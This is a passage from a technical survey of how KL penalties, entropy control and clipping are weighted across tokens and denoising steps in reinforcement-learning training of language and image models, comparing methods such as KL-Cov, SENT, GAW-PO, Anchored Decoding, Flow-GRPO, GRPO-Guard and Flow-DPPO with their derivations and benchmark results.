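Without a penalty on confident tokens, the model's entropy fell quickly and its answers became repetitive. With too large a penalty, it learned slowly. (Liu and colleagues write that the run without the penalty ended below DAPO, but their own scores put it slightly above.)

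These runs support some penalty on confident tokens. They don't show that freeing uncertain tokens from it helps, because none of them applied the same coefficient of 0.001 to every token. Liu and colleagues say that a uniform penalty slows learning and lowers final performance, but they give no figures.

### Slowing the loss of entropy

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, the loss of entropy during training. When 11 language models were trained on mathematics and programming without a KL penalty, their average token entropy fell almost to zero. About 73% of the fall, and 76% of the improvement in accuracy, came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. A model that is nearly certain of every token writes much the same answer each time, which leaves GRPO few differences between answers to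 learn from.

Their analysis relates this collapse to a covariance. For a small update of size η, the change in entropy at a given position is approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\ln\pi(y),\,A(y)\big)$$

where A(y) is the advantage of token y. Entropy falls when training makes likely tokens more likely or unlikely tokens less likely. To find the tokens responsible, Cui and colleagues gave each token in a batch a score:

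$$c_t=\big(\ln\pi(y_t)-\overline{\ln\pi}\big)\big(A_t-\overline{A}\big)$$

The bars denote averages over the batch. KL-Cov applies a penalty with a coefficient of 1 to the highest-scoring tokens and none to the rest. It penalizes 0.2% of tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about two in a 1,000-token answer, and 0.02% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

Cui and colleagues motivate the method partly by confident tokens in successful answers, but most of the highest-scoring tokens at the start of training must have been unlikely tokens in answers with below-average rewards. A token's log-probability can exceed the average by at most the average surprise per token, which is usually below 1 nat. With eight answers per prompt, the advantage can't exceed about 2.6. A confident token in a correct answer could therefore score at most about 2.6, yet the top 0.02% of tokens initially averaged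 5.65. A token with a probability of around 0.3% in an answer with an advantage of −1 would get such a score.

So KL-Cov mainly stops training from eliminating options that the model already rarely takes. This agrees with *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which found that entropy fell faster when clipping no longer limited how far an update could lower a token's probability. Removing the limit on increases had the opposite effect. The paper concludes that suitable clipping can prevent entropy collapse without any KL penalty.

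KL-Cov penalizes divergence from the version of the model that generated the current batch, not from the original reference, so it limits how fast the model changes but not how far it moves in total. For example, if a model moves from 50% "Yes" to 90% in ten equal steps, the divergences between successive versions add up to only about 0.04 nats, while the divergence from the starting point is 0.368 nats.

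The published code penalizes the absolute value of the log-ratio between the two versions. This has no effect on the first of the eight updates made with each batch, because the versions are still identical. In later updates, it pulls each selected token's probability back toward its starting value with constant strength. At a coefficient of 1, this pull is enough to cancel the effect of any advantage between −1 and 1, so the probabilities of most selected tokens barely change.

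Average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 38.6% with GRPO to 40.6% with KL-Cov for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model. A related method, Clip-Cov, ignores the training signal from a few high-scoring tokens and uses no KL penalty. It reached 40.4% and 50.3%, so most of the benefit seems to come from restraining these tokens, whether or not a KL penalty is used to do it. Cui and colleagues also tried a uniform penalty against the original reference, which kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

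Later comparisons make the link between entropy and accuracy look weaker. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), Clip-Cov had the highest average accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter model and KL-Cov for a 7-billion-parameter one. At 7 billion parameters, however, DAPO did best on MATH-500, and GTPO still reached 71% even though its entropy fell almost to zero early in training. Late in the Clip-Cov run at that size, MATH-500 accuracy dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), by contrast, Clip-Cov held entropy between about 0.64 and 0.73 throughout a long run, so entropy control can apparently work as intended in one setting and fail in another.

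Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, combined entropy with covariance in a method called SENT. It uses three coefficients:

$$\beta_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{for the most uncertain 20\% of tokens}\\ 0.5 & \text{for most of the other 80\%}\\ 2 & \text{for those of the 80\% with the highest covariance scores}\end{cases}$$

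Unlike KL-Cov, SENT penalizes divergence from the original reference. It also orders the training problems from easy to hard, judging difficulty by how much the model's final answers vary over repeated attempts.

Cao and colleagues tested its parts separately on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table shows average scores across six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

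| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| GRPO | 35.4% |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 41.0% |
| GRPO with problems ordered by difficulty | 42.1% |
| GRPO with a penalty on confident tokens | 42.3% |
| GRPO with no updates on confident tokens | 42.6% |
| GRPO with SENT's three coefficients | 43.3% |
| Full SENT | 43.8% |

Ordering the problems, which involves no token rule, helped about as much as penalizing confident tokens. The stronger penalty on high-covariance tokens added one more percentage point. Ignoring confident tokens, the approach of *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, did slightly better than penalizing them. That result is some evidence against the argument, made by both Liu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues, that masking these tokens harms learning.

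The baseline is also weak. Ordinary GRPO left the model worse than it was before training, so much of SENT's advantage of more than eight points may reflect a poor GRPO run. On a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, SENT raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 11.3% to 19.8%, but it scored 73.8% on MATH-500, below GRPO's 74.8%.

### Weighting preference pairs and single words

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, without a separate reward model. It has no explicit KL term, but token weights in DPO still act as penalty coefficients. At the optimum for any schedule, the soft-value formula gives

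$$\beta_t\,\delta_t=V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})-V_t(s_t),\qquad\text{so}\qquad\sum_t\beta_t\,\delta_t=r-V_1$$

where δ_t is the log-ratio between the trained model and the reference. Both responses answer the same prompt, so V_1 cancels when DPO compares them. A weighted sum of log-ratios can therefore stand in for the reward, with each weight acting as that token's coefficient. This works only if the weight depends on the text before the token and nothing else.

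Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, put weights on the rejected response alone:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_t\delta_t^{\text{preferred}}-\sum_t w_t\,\delta_t^{\text{rejected}}\Big]\Big)$$

Ordinary DPO pushes down every token of a rejected answer, including correct calculations that happen to precede the mistake. (By their account, Token-level DPO, which Zeng and colleagues proposed in 2024, derives its objective from token-level advantages but still weights all tokens equally.) GAW-PO asks whether pushing a token down would also make preferred answers less likely. It computes the gradient that would raise the rejected token's probability and takes its dot product with the gradient for the preferred response. It does the same with the average gradient for all preferred responses, and keeps the larger product s_t. The weight is

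$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

A token whose gradient agrees with the preferred responses gets a low weight, which protects it. These weights depend on the token and on which response it came from, so they don't correspond to a single KL-penalised objective.

A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained with GAW-PO on about 209,000 preference pairs beat DPO by an average of 0.97 points over 11 benchmarks, and the best competing method by 0.65. As β decreased, DPO's performance dropped sharply while GAW-PO's kept improving.

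Part of the gain may have a simpler explanation. GAW-PO's formula divides by the largest score, which keeps every weight between 0.27 and 0.73, so the method roughly halves the push against rejected answers, whichever tokens it protects. No token can reach a weight of 1, which Dutulescu and colleagues describe as ordinary DPO. A run with every rejected token weighted at 0.5 would show how much of the gain depends on the choice of tokens.

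A penalty can also single out particular words wherever they appear. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, wanted to make models refuse harmful requests without losing other abilities. They built a "teacher" by adding a fixed vector to the original model's internal activity, which made it refuse everything. They then compared its next-token probabilities with the original model's over many refusals, and selected the 50 vocabulary items that the vector most often favoured. Training on 100 harmful requests minimised

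$$\sum_{v\in S}\pi(v\mid s_t)\,\ln\frac{\pi(v\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v\mid s_t)}$$

where S is the set of 50 items. This pulls the model towards the teacher and leaves the other words without any penalty.

A full KL divergence is lowest when the two distributions match. Restricting the sum moves that minimum. For a single word to which the teacher gives probability q, the term p ln(p/q) is lowest at p = q/e, or 37% of the teacher's probability, because the sum leaves out the terms for the other words. If the teacher starts with "I" 90% of the time, the loss is lowest at 33%. Training to convergence on the loss as written would therefore not reproduce the teacher.

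The method nevertheless worked well on some models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate of harmful answers on seven safety tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and the average score on five general tests rose from 68.9 to 69.2. For Llama-3-8B, the rate of harmful answers fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%, while a competing method reached 2.5%. The competing methods used different objectives and at least 100 times as much data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of restricting the penalty to 50 words.

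### A cap with carry-over

*Anchored Decoding* limits divergence while a model generates text, with no training at all. It combines a strong "risky" model that may have memorized copyrighted books with a weaker "safe" model trained only on openly licensed text. The safe model serves as the reference. At each token, the method samples from the distribution closest to the risky model's that stays within k_t nats of the safe model's. The solution is a weighted geometric mean:

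$$p_t\;\propto\;p_{\text{safe}}^{\;\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\;p_{\text{risky}}^{\;1/(1+\lambda)}$$

A quick numerical search finds the λ that just meets the limit. If the risky model is already within k_t nats, λ is zero and the method samples from it directly.

Tokens are numbered from zero here. With a basic allowance of k nats per token, the limit at token t is

$$k_t=\max\Big(0,\;(t+1)k-\sum_{i<t}a_i-\delta_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

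where a_i is the divergence already used at token i. The last term is a debt that the prompt incurs. It is the average of the five largest log-ratios in the prompt that favour the risky model, so the opening of a famous novel incurs a large one. With k at 1 and a debt of 2.5, the first two tokens come entirely from the safe model and the third has a limit of 0.5 nats. If the third uses only 0.1, the fourth can use 1.4.

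The guarantee follows from the chain rule. No token can use more than its limit k, so the total along any text is at most K = k × T_max, where T_max is the maximum length. The average over texts, which is the KL divergence between whole responses, can't exceed K either.

Because KL is an average, such a bound can still allow passages that the safe model would almost never produce. If the safe model would produce a passage with probability e^(−150), a limit of 15 nats on the divergence between whole responses alone would still allow it about one time in ten. *Anchored Decoding* also gives a version that limits the largest possible log-ratio, which rules this out. That version produced more fluent text at a given level of copying, but the text was less factually accurate.

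With Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model, the method removed at least 75% of the excess copying while scoring 0.53 for factual accuracy. The best competing method scored 0.44 at that level of protection, and the safe model alone scored 0.09. Carrying unused divergence forward gave a better trade-off than either a fixed limit or a single total that the model could use at any point. Copied passages tended to start near the beginning of a response, so using the whole total early would leave the riskiest part unprotected. Removing the prompt's debt also worsened the trade-off.

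### Which tokens to protect

Some of these rules conflict. Suppose the reference model is evenly split between "so" and "but" at some point in a proof, and training raises "so" to 99%. Vassoyan and colleagues' rule barely penalizes the change, because it uses the reference model's entropy, which is high. SENT uses the current model's entropy, which has fallen to 0.06 nats. It would probably class the token as confident and penalize the 0.64 nats of divergence, pulling the model back towards an even split. Archer also uses current entropy, so it too could start to penalize a decision it had previously left unconstrained.

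Whether that change helps or hurts depends on whether "but" ever leads to a correct answer that "so" would miss. If it does, a developer who samples many answers and keeps the best may not want to lose "but", though one who needs only one good answer may be happy to.

A developer could use both KL-Cov and Archer, because KL-Cov limits how fast the model changes, while Archer limits how far it moves from the reference. The two may seem to conflict more than they do, because the unlikely tokens that KL-Cov restrains probably occur often at uncertain positions, where Archer relaxes its penalty.

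Different starting models may explain another disagreement. Cui and colleagues started with base models and found that a uniform reference penalty lowered accuracy. Liu and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger one, and found that removing the penalty from confident tokens hurt performance. They cite an earlier argument that dropping the penalty suits base models better than models with extensive supervised training. Neither group tested both kinds of model with and without the penalty.

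Protecting the first tokens serves other purposes. Qi and colleagues constrained the first five to preserve refusals, and *Anchored Decoding* protects the opening because copying tends to start there. In mathematics, a strong penalty on the opening could block most of the improvement. Olmo's gain came largely from starting more answers with "Okay", which such a penalty would discourage.

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about over-optimization, because they measure accuracy on problems with checkable answers. Cui and colleagues chose such problems "to avoid reward hacking". When the reward is correct, a uniform coefficient already gives the most reward for a given total divergence, so any advantage of these rules must come from better exploration or more stable training. GAW-PO comes closest to testing over-optimization, since it learns from preferences and degraded less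 at low values of β, but it also measures benchmark accuracy and doesn't track a proxy reward against true quality.

Success on mathematics may not carry over to a learned reward model. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, but not whether the reward is reliable there. Suppose a reward model overvalues confident writing. The model being trained could be quite uncertain whether to write "may" or "will", and Archer would then relax the penalty where the reward is misleading.

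## The unequal weights hidden in the diffusion and flow penalty

Developers of image models usually set one penalty coefficient for all the denoising steps. But the KL divergence at a step also depends on how much noise the sampler adds there, so the same change in the network's output can produce a penalty many times larger at one step than at another, even if nobody chose to weight the steps differently.

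### The divergence between two noisy steps

At each step, the random sampler computes a mean, which is a slightly cleaner version of the current image, and adds Gaussian noise to it. The trained model and the reference have different means, μ and μ_ref, but the sampler adds noise with the same standard deviation s to both. For a sampled next image x, the log-ratio between the two models is

$$\delta=\frac{\|x-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2-\|x-\mu\|^2}{2s^2}$$

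where the double bars with a square mean the sum of squares over every value in the image. If x comes from the trained model, the second sum averages Ds², where D is the number of values. The first averages Ds² plus the squared distance between the means. The Ds² terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\frac{\|\mu-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{2s^2}$$

Shifting a single value by 0.05 under noise of 0.1 costs 0.125 nats. Under noise of 0.05, the same shift costs 0.5 nats.

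The formula is exact and gives the same divergence in both directions, so there is no need to choose between k1, k2 and k3 as in language model training. The gradient is still missing a term, however, because differentiating the penalty step by step ignores how an early step affects the divergence of later ones.

### Flow-GRPO's penalty

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted GRPO to flow models and tested it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Time t runs from 1, which is pure noise, to 0, the finished image. An intermediate image is (1 − t) times a clean image plus t times noise, and the network predicts the velocity, which is the noise minus the clean image. The sampler adds noise with standard deviation σ_t√Δt, where Δt is the step size and

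$$\sigma_t=a\sqrt{\frac{t}{1-t}}$$

The constant a sets the overall noise level. If the trained model's velocity differs from the reference's by Δv, the means differ by

$$\left(1+\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)\Delta t\,\Delta v=\left(1+\frac{a^2}{2}\right)\Delta t\,\Delta v$$

With this noise schedule, the factor in brackets is the same at every step. Putting the difference into the Gaussian formula gives

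$$\mathrm{KL}_t=\frac{(1+a^2/2)^2}{2a^2}\;\Delta t\;\frac{1-t}{t}\;\|\Delta v\|^2$$

At the paper's noise level of 0.7, the leading constant is 1.58. For steps of equal size, only the factor (1 − t)/t varies, and it is 0.11 at t = 0.9, 1 at t = 0.5 and 9 at t = 0.1. A given change in velocity therefore adds 81 times as much to the penalty at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. This is because the sampler adds less noise late in the generation, when t is small, so the same change is larger relative to the noise.

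The formula can't be used at t = 1, where σ_t is infinite. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the code avoids this by using the next step's time in the denominator. With ten equal steps, the first step then has the lowest weight, about 1/140 of the last step's. Real samplers may also use steps of different sizes, and a larger step gets a larger penalty for the same change in velocity.

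Early steps matter a great deal to the picture, however. Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, give the ratio of signal to noise for image detail of spatial frequency k as

$$\left(\frac{1-t}{t}\right)^2\frac{1}{|k|^{\alpha}}$$

where α is a positive constant. Coarse features have low frequencies, so they emerge from the noise first, and fine texture emerges last. When Savani and colleagues estimated the reward after each step, it also changed most during the early steps. Measured by velocity, then, the penalty is lightest while the composition is forming.

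These unequal weights are consistent with the tilted distribution, which requires equal weight per nat, not per unit of velocity. But a nat here measures how easily one could tell the two models apart through the training sampler's noise, and flow models normally generate images without that noise. Under a simple deterministic sampler, a change in velocity moves the image by Δt times Δv, whether the step is early or late, but the training penalty for equal movements differs greatly between steps.

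The coefficient can also look larger than it effectively is. Liu and colleagues used 0.04 for two of their tasks and 0.01 for the third, which look like ordinary values for a language model. But Wu and colleagues, following Flow-GRPO's convention, divide the divergence by the number of values in the latent image, the compressed image that the network works on. For a latent image with 16,384 values, a coefficient of 0.04 on this average is equivalent to 0.0000024 per nat of the total divergence.

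### The weights depend on what is compared

Given the current image x_t, the network's output can be written as a velocity v, a predicted clean image x_t − tv, or predicted noise x_t + (1 − t)v. Changing the velocity by Δv changes the predicted clean image by −tΔv and the predicted noise by (1 − t)Δv, so the same KL divergence has a different set of weights in each of the three forms.

| Quantity compared | Weight on its squared difference | t = 0.9 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.1 |
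|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | (1 − t)/t | 0.11 | 1 | 9 |
| Predicted clean image | (1 − t)/t³ | 0.14 | 4 | 900 |
| Predicted noise | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 |

For the clean image, the range of weights grows from 81-fold to more than 6,500-fold. For the noise, the weights are equal at the two ends and lowest in the middle. A developer who wants a "uniform" penalty therefore has to specify which quantity it should be uniform in.

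### Diffusion-DPO's missing weight

Diffusion-DPO (Wallace et al., 2023), which applies DPO to pairs of images, shows the effect of dropping the weight. Ordinary DPO would need the log-ratio of each finished image, which is intractable, so Diffusion-DPO starts from the log-ratio of the whole denoising sequence.

*Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) summarises the rest of the derivation. The sum over T steps equals T times the average step. Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions, then allows training to use one random step at a time, minimising an upper bound on the original loss instead of the loss itself. A further approximation avoids generating the sequence. Training adds noise to the finished pictures, and both models predict the noise.

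Each step's log-ratio then becomes a weighted difference of squared errors. In the notation of *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\big(-\beta\,T\,\omega(\lambda_t)\,\Delta\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function and λ_t is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Δ is the trained model's squared error minus the reference's on the preferred picture, less the same difference on the rejected one. The weight ω comes from the Gaussian formula, so it should vary with the step, but Diffusion-DPO treats it as a constant, as is usual when training diffusion models.

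On the noise path that flow models use, the exact weight on a squared noise error is proportional to 1/(t(1 − t)) for small steps, as in the table. Replacing it with a constant has roughly the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient by t(1 − t), because weights on log-ratios in DPO act as coefficients. A step at t = 0.5 then gets a coefficient 2.8 times as high as one at t = 0.1 or 0.9, and 25 times as high as one at t = 0.01. Diffusion-DPO's equal weights on squared errors therefore make its penalty per nat vary across steps, whereas Flow-GRPO penalizes every nat equally and so weights the squared errors unequally.

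The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) raises the related objection that the basic method assumes people's preferences apply equally at every denoising step. Later variants use preferences that depend on the step.

### How the sampler's noise sets the price

The noise schedule is a choice, and other choices give other weights. For any schedule, the KL divergence per unit of step size and squared velocity difference is

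$$\frac12\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_t}+\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}\right)^2$$

DanceGRPO, another adaptation of GRPO to image models, keeps σ constant. The table compares the two schedules at a noise level of 0.7 and also lists the lowest value any σ could give.

| Time | Flow-GRPO's schedule | Constant noise | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.08 | 0.11 |
| t = 0.5 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1 |
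| t = 0.1 | 14.2 | 10.5 | 9 |

Constant noise makes the penalty for an early change six times as large and the penalty for a late one about a quarter smaller, which narrows the range from 81-fold to about tenfold. At a constant noise level of 0.3, the range is only twofold, although the penalty for every change is larger.

The lowest possible weight is exactly (1 − t)/t, so the 81-fold range isn't specific to Flow-GRPO. Reaching this minimum at every step requires Flow-GRPO's schedule with a = √2. A flatter schedule evens out the weights by penalizing early changes more than necessary.

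Changing the noise level *a* scales every weight by the same factor. A given change in velocity adds about 32 times as much to the penalty at *a* = 0.1 as at 0.7. Liu and colleagues found that training was slow at 0.1 and sped up as they raised *a* to 0.7. They attribute the speedup to the wider exploration that noise allows. But less noise also tightens any limit based on the models' probabilities, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

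The same arithmetic affects how strongly the reward acts at each step. *PCPO* (2025) attributes the uneven weights in the reward's gradient to the mathematics of the sampler, and redesigns a diffusion sampler's noise schedule to make the weights equal.

Removing the noise makes the per-step KL useless. As s shrinks in the Gaussian formula, the divergence grows without limit. At zero noise, each model moves to a single point, and the divergence is infinite unless the two points coincide. The divergence between the two models' distributions of finished images can still be small, because the starting noise remains random. If the reference leaves a standard normal starting value unchanged and the trained model adds 0.1 to it, the outcome KL is 0.005 nats, while the path KL is infinite.

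This is one reason that reinforcement learning on flow models adds noise. Some methods add it only at certain steps. *UniGRPO* (2026) takes noisy steps within a window, computes its policy objective on those steps and runs the rest deterministically. With a sampler like this, a per-step KL penalty can cover only the noisy steps. The same network also runs the deterministic steps, where its velocities can change without adding to the penalty.

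### Clipping as a second limit

Besides the KL penalty, image training often uses the same kind of clipping that DAPO uses for text. The clipping applies to r, the ratio of the current model's probability density for a sampled step to that of the version that generated the batch. The training objective doesn't improve when r rises above 1 + ε for images with above-average rewards, or when it falls below 1 − ε for the others.

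Savani and colleagues note that if every update uses fresh images from the current model, r is always 1. Clipping then does nothing, so the KL penalty is the only restraint.

Otherwise, the noise schedule affects clipping in much the same way as it affects the penalty. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Controlled GRPO*, derive the exact distribution of the log-ratio from a given noisy image:

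$$\ln r\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(-\frac{\lambda}{2},\;\lambda\right),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\|\mu_{\mathrm{new}}-\mu_{\mathrm{old}}\|^2}{s^2}$$

The KL divergence between the two versions at that step is λ/2. Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, the same change in velocity gives a λ 81 times larger at t = 0.1 than at t = 0.9. The log-ratios therefore spread nine times as widely at t = 0.1, so a single clipping range can't suit both steps.

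The true ratio always averages 1, because a few large ratios offset many that are slightly below 1. But the code divides the log-ratio by the number of values D before taking the exponential. The log-ratio then has mean −λ/(2D) and standard deviation √λ/D. Once λ exceeds 4, the typical ratio lies more than one standard deviation below 1, whatever D is, and the large ratios no longer bring the average back up.

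Wang, Priye and colleagues checked this on a small test version of Stable Diffusion 3. At the last step, they measured a mean log-ratio of −0.0027, as the formula predicted, and the standard deviation was about 0.0009. Their figures imply that D was about 16,400, so the KL divergence between successive versions of the model was about 44 nats at that step alone.

With a clipping range of 0.0001, almost every ratio in such a distribution would fall below the lower limit. Clipping would then block most updates that lower the probability of poorly rewarded steps, but almost none that raise the probability of well-rewarded ones.

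### GRPO-Guard

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) had already reported this failure in full-sized models. In Flow-GRPO, the average ratio was below 1, and the spread grew towards the low-noise steps. No ratio at any step exceeded the upper limit, which is meant to check overconfident updates. Large numbers of ratios fell below the lower limit only at the final step.

They attribute the shift to the negative mean of the log-ratio. That explains the typical ratio but not the average, because the true ratio averages 1 even though its log has a negative mean. Dividing by D lowers the average.

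Their correction, RatioNorm, adds back the expected shift and removes the effect of the noise level:

$$\ln\hat r=s\left(\ln r+\frac{\|\mu_{\mathrm{new}}-\mu_{\mathrm{old}}\|^2}{2s^2}\right),\qquad s=\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

The corrected log-ratio averages zero, and its spread now depends on how far the mean has moved rather than on that distance relative to the noise. The clipping limit is therefore, in effect, a limit on movement of the image rather than on nats. In the paper's experiments, clipping then acted about equally often in both directions at every step.

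GRPO-Guard also divides each step's loss by Δt. Gradient sizes varied about 20-fold across steps in Flow-GRPO, and the full GRPO-Guard method reduced this to about 2.5-fold.

The team compared the proxy reward with HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, three other learned measures of image quality. The quality score in the table is the average of these measures relative to the original model, which scores 1. GenEval checks whether a picture has the right objects, colours and positions, and PickScore predicts which picture people would choose. The baseline is Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and DanceGRPO for FLUX.1-dev, another image generator.

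| Model | Training reward | Proxy, baseline | Proxy, GRPO-Guard | Quality, baseline | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

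GRPO-Guard produced higher quality than Flow-GRPO in all five comparisons, at nearly equal proxy scores. It didn't prevent over-optimization entirely, since quality on the first task still ended 11% below the original model's. The quality measure can also miss visible defects. In the PickScore row, both models score well above the original, yet the GRPO-Guard paper reports that Flow-GRPO's version drew nearly identical faces and distorted bodies. Human judges compared 100 pairs of pictures on the GenEval and text tasks and preferred GRPO-Guard's.

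In a separate test of the components on text rendering, correcting the mean alone greatly slowed the loss of quality. Equalising the spread helped further but slightly slowed learning. This is fair evidence that effective clipping limits matter. In the main comparison, however, GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate than the baseline (a third as high for Stable Diffusion 3.5), so the ratios may not account for all of the difference.

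None of these runs had a KL penalty. For the text task, the supplement to *GRPO-Guard* adds one with a coefficient of 0.04. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO considerably. GRPO-Guard with the same penalty learned faster and reached a higher quality score. Clipping, like KL-Cov, limits only how fast the model changes, so it doesn't replace a penalty against the reference.

### Measuring the divergence directly

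*Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that centring the ratios leaves the underlying problem in place, because a single ratio depends heavily on the random noise in that sample. If two versions of a model differ by 0.02 nats at a step, the log-ratio has a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so chance largely decides whether clipping applies. The exact divergence takes no extra work to compute, because training already calculates both means.

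Flow-DPPO blocks an update only if the step's KL divergence from the earlier version exceeds a threshold and the update would increase that divergence further. The threshold is the same in nats at every step, so under Flow-GRPO's noise schedule it allows a velocity change nine times as large at t = 0.9 as at t = 0.1. Flow-DPPO makes the limit reliable but still allows larger changes at early steps, a bias that RatioNorm removes.

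They trained several models on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, and measured how far each ended up from its reference model. These results are for training on GenEval2 alone, with Flow-GRPO's sampler.

| Method | KL from reference, FLUX.2 (9 billion parameters) | KL from reference, Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 0.00077 | 0.00234 |
| GRPO-Guard | 0.00107 | 0.00205 |
| Flow-DPPO | 0.00017 | 0.00116 |

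GRPO-Guard ended further from the reference than Flow-GRPO on one model and closer on the other, so lower total divergence can't explain its benefits in general. In a second set of runs that combined several rewards, Flow-DPPO scored 57.7 on GenEval2 with FLUX.2, compared with 49.0 for GRPO-Guard and 46.8 for Flow-GRPO. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it barely beat GRPO-Guard, 48.1 to 47.8.

Wang, Priye and colleagues still normalised ratios, but used the predicted mean and spread, and reduced the weight of any step whose divergence exceeded a budget. With PickScore as the reward on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the divergence at late steps under RatioNorm rose to about 3.4 times that budget, and the score fell from 0.833 to 0.813 between training steps 40 and 80. Their method kept improving and finished at 0.836 on held-out prompts, against 0.828 for RatioNorm's best version.

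The advantage mostly disappeared on FLUX.1-dev, where plain Flow-GRPO matched the new method on PickScore (0.8430 and 0.8429) and both beat RatioNorm (0.8383). The three methods were indistinguishable on GenEval. Uneven ratios are real and predictable, but correcting them doesn't reliably improve the result.

### Models that generate in four steps

The choice of sampler matters more when a model takes only a few large steps. Developers now compress many generators into four-step versions, in which each step covers a wide range of noise levels. Wu and colleagues looked for the sampler that gives the smallest KL penalty, in nats, for a given change in velocity.

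This needs a constraint, because adding enough noise can make any divergence small. They consider a step from time t to a later stage s, such as from 0.5 to 0.25. The new image should contain noise of total size s. The sampler can keep some of the noise that the network predicts is already there, with coefficient b, and add fresh noise, with coefficient c, as long as b² + c² = s². For this family of samplers,

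$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac12G^2\|\Delta v\|^2,\qquad G=\frac{t(1-s)-(1-t)\,b}{\sqrt{s^2-b^2}}$$

Keeping more of the old noise reduces the effect of a velocity change on the mean, but it also leaves less fresh noise to hide the change. The best balance is

$$b=\frac{s^2(1-t)}{t(1-s)},\qquad G^2=\frac{(t-s)(t+s-2ts)}{s^2}$$

This is a version of DPM-Solver++, an existing sampler. For very small steps, the KL formula reduces to Δt(1 − t)/t times the squared velocity difference, which is the same minimum as before.

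The next table applies the formulas to a four-step model with evenly spaced steps and gives the nats per unit of squared velocity difference at each random step. The final step, from 0.25 to 0, is deterministic. Flow-CPS is an earlier sampler from the same family that keeps a fixed proportion of the old noise, and the table uses its best-performing setting, 0.7. Flow-GRPO's sampler also has a noise level of 0.7, with no cap on the noise it adds.

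| Step | Best balance | Flow-CPS | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0.75 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.064 |
| 0.75 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 to 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.40 |

Flow-GRPO's lower figures come from breaking the constraint. In the step from 0.5 to 0.25, it adds fresh noise of 0.35 to an image that should contain only 0.25 in total. Flow-CPS is close to the best balance, but even the best balance leaves an 18-fold difference between the first and third steps. A sampler in this family that minimises the divergence therefore cannot also spread it evenly across the steps.

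Wu and colleagues' method, Geo-FSRL, deals with the remaining unevenness by weighting the loss. It divides each step's KL penalty by G², so that equal velocity differences are penalized equally at every step. It also divides the reward part of the loss by G, so the penalty coefficient is effectively proportional to 1/G. In the example, a nat at the first step is penalized 4.2 times as heavily, relative to the reward, as a nat at the third.

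They trained a four-step version of Qwen-Image, a model with 20 billion parameters, to score well on HPSv3, a model of human preferences. Its score on new prompts rose from 12.17 to 14.05 with Geo-FSRL, 13.90 with Flow-CPS and 13.62 with Flow-GRPO. When they removed the weights on the reward part, Geo-FSRL scored 13.61 and Flow-CPS 13.69, so the sampler itself contributed little to the lead over Flow-CPS. Every run in that comparison kept the weights on the KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether evening out the penalty helped.

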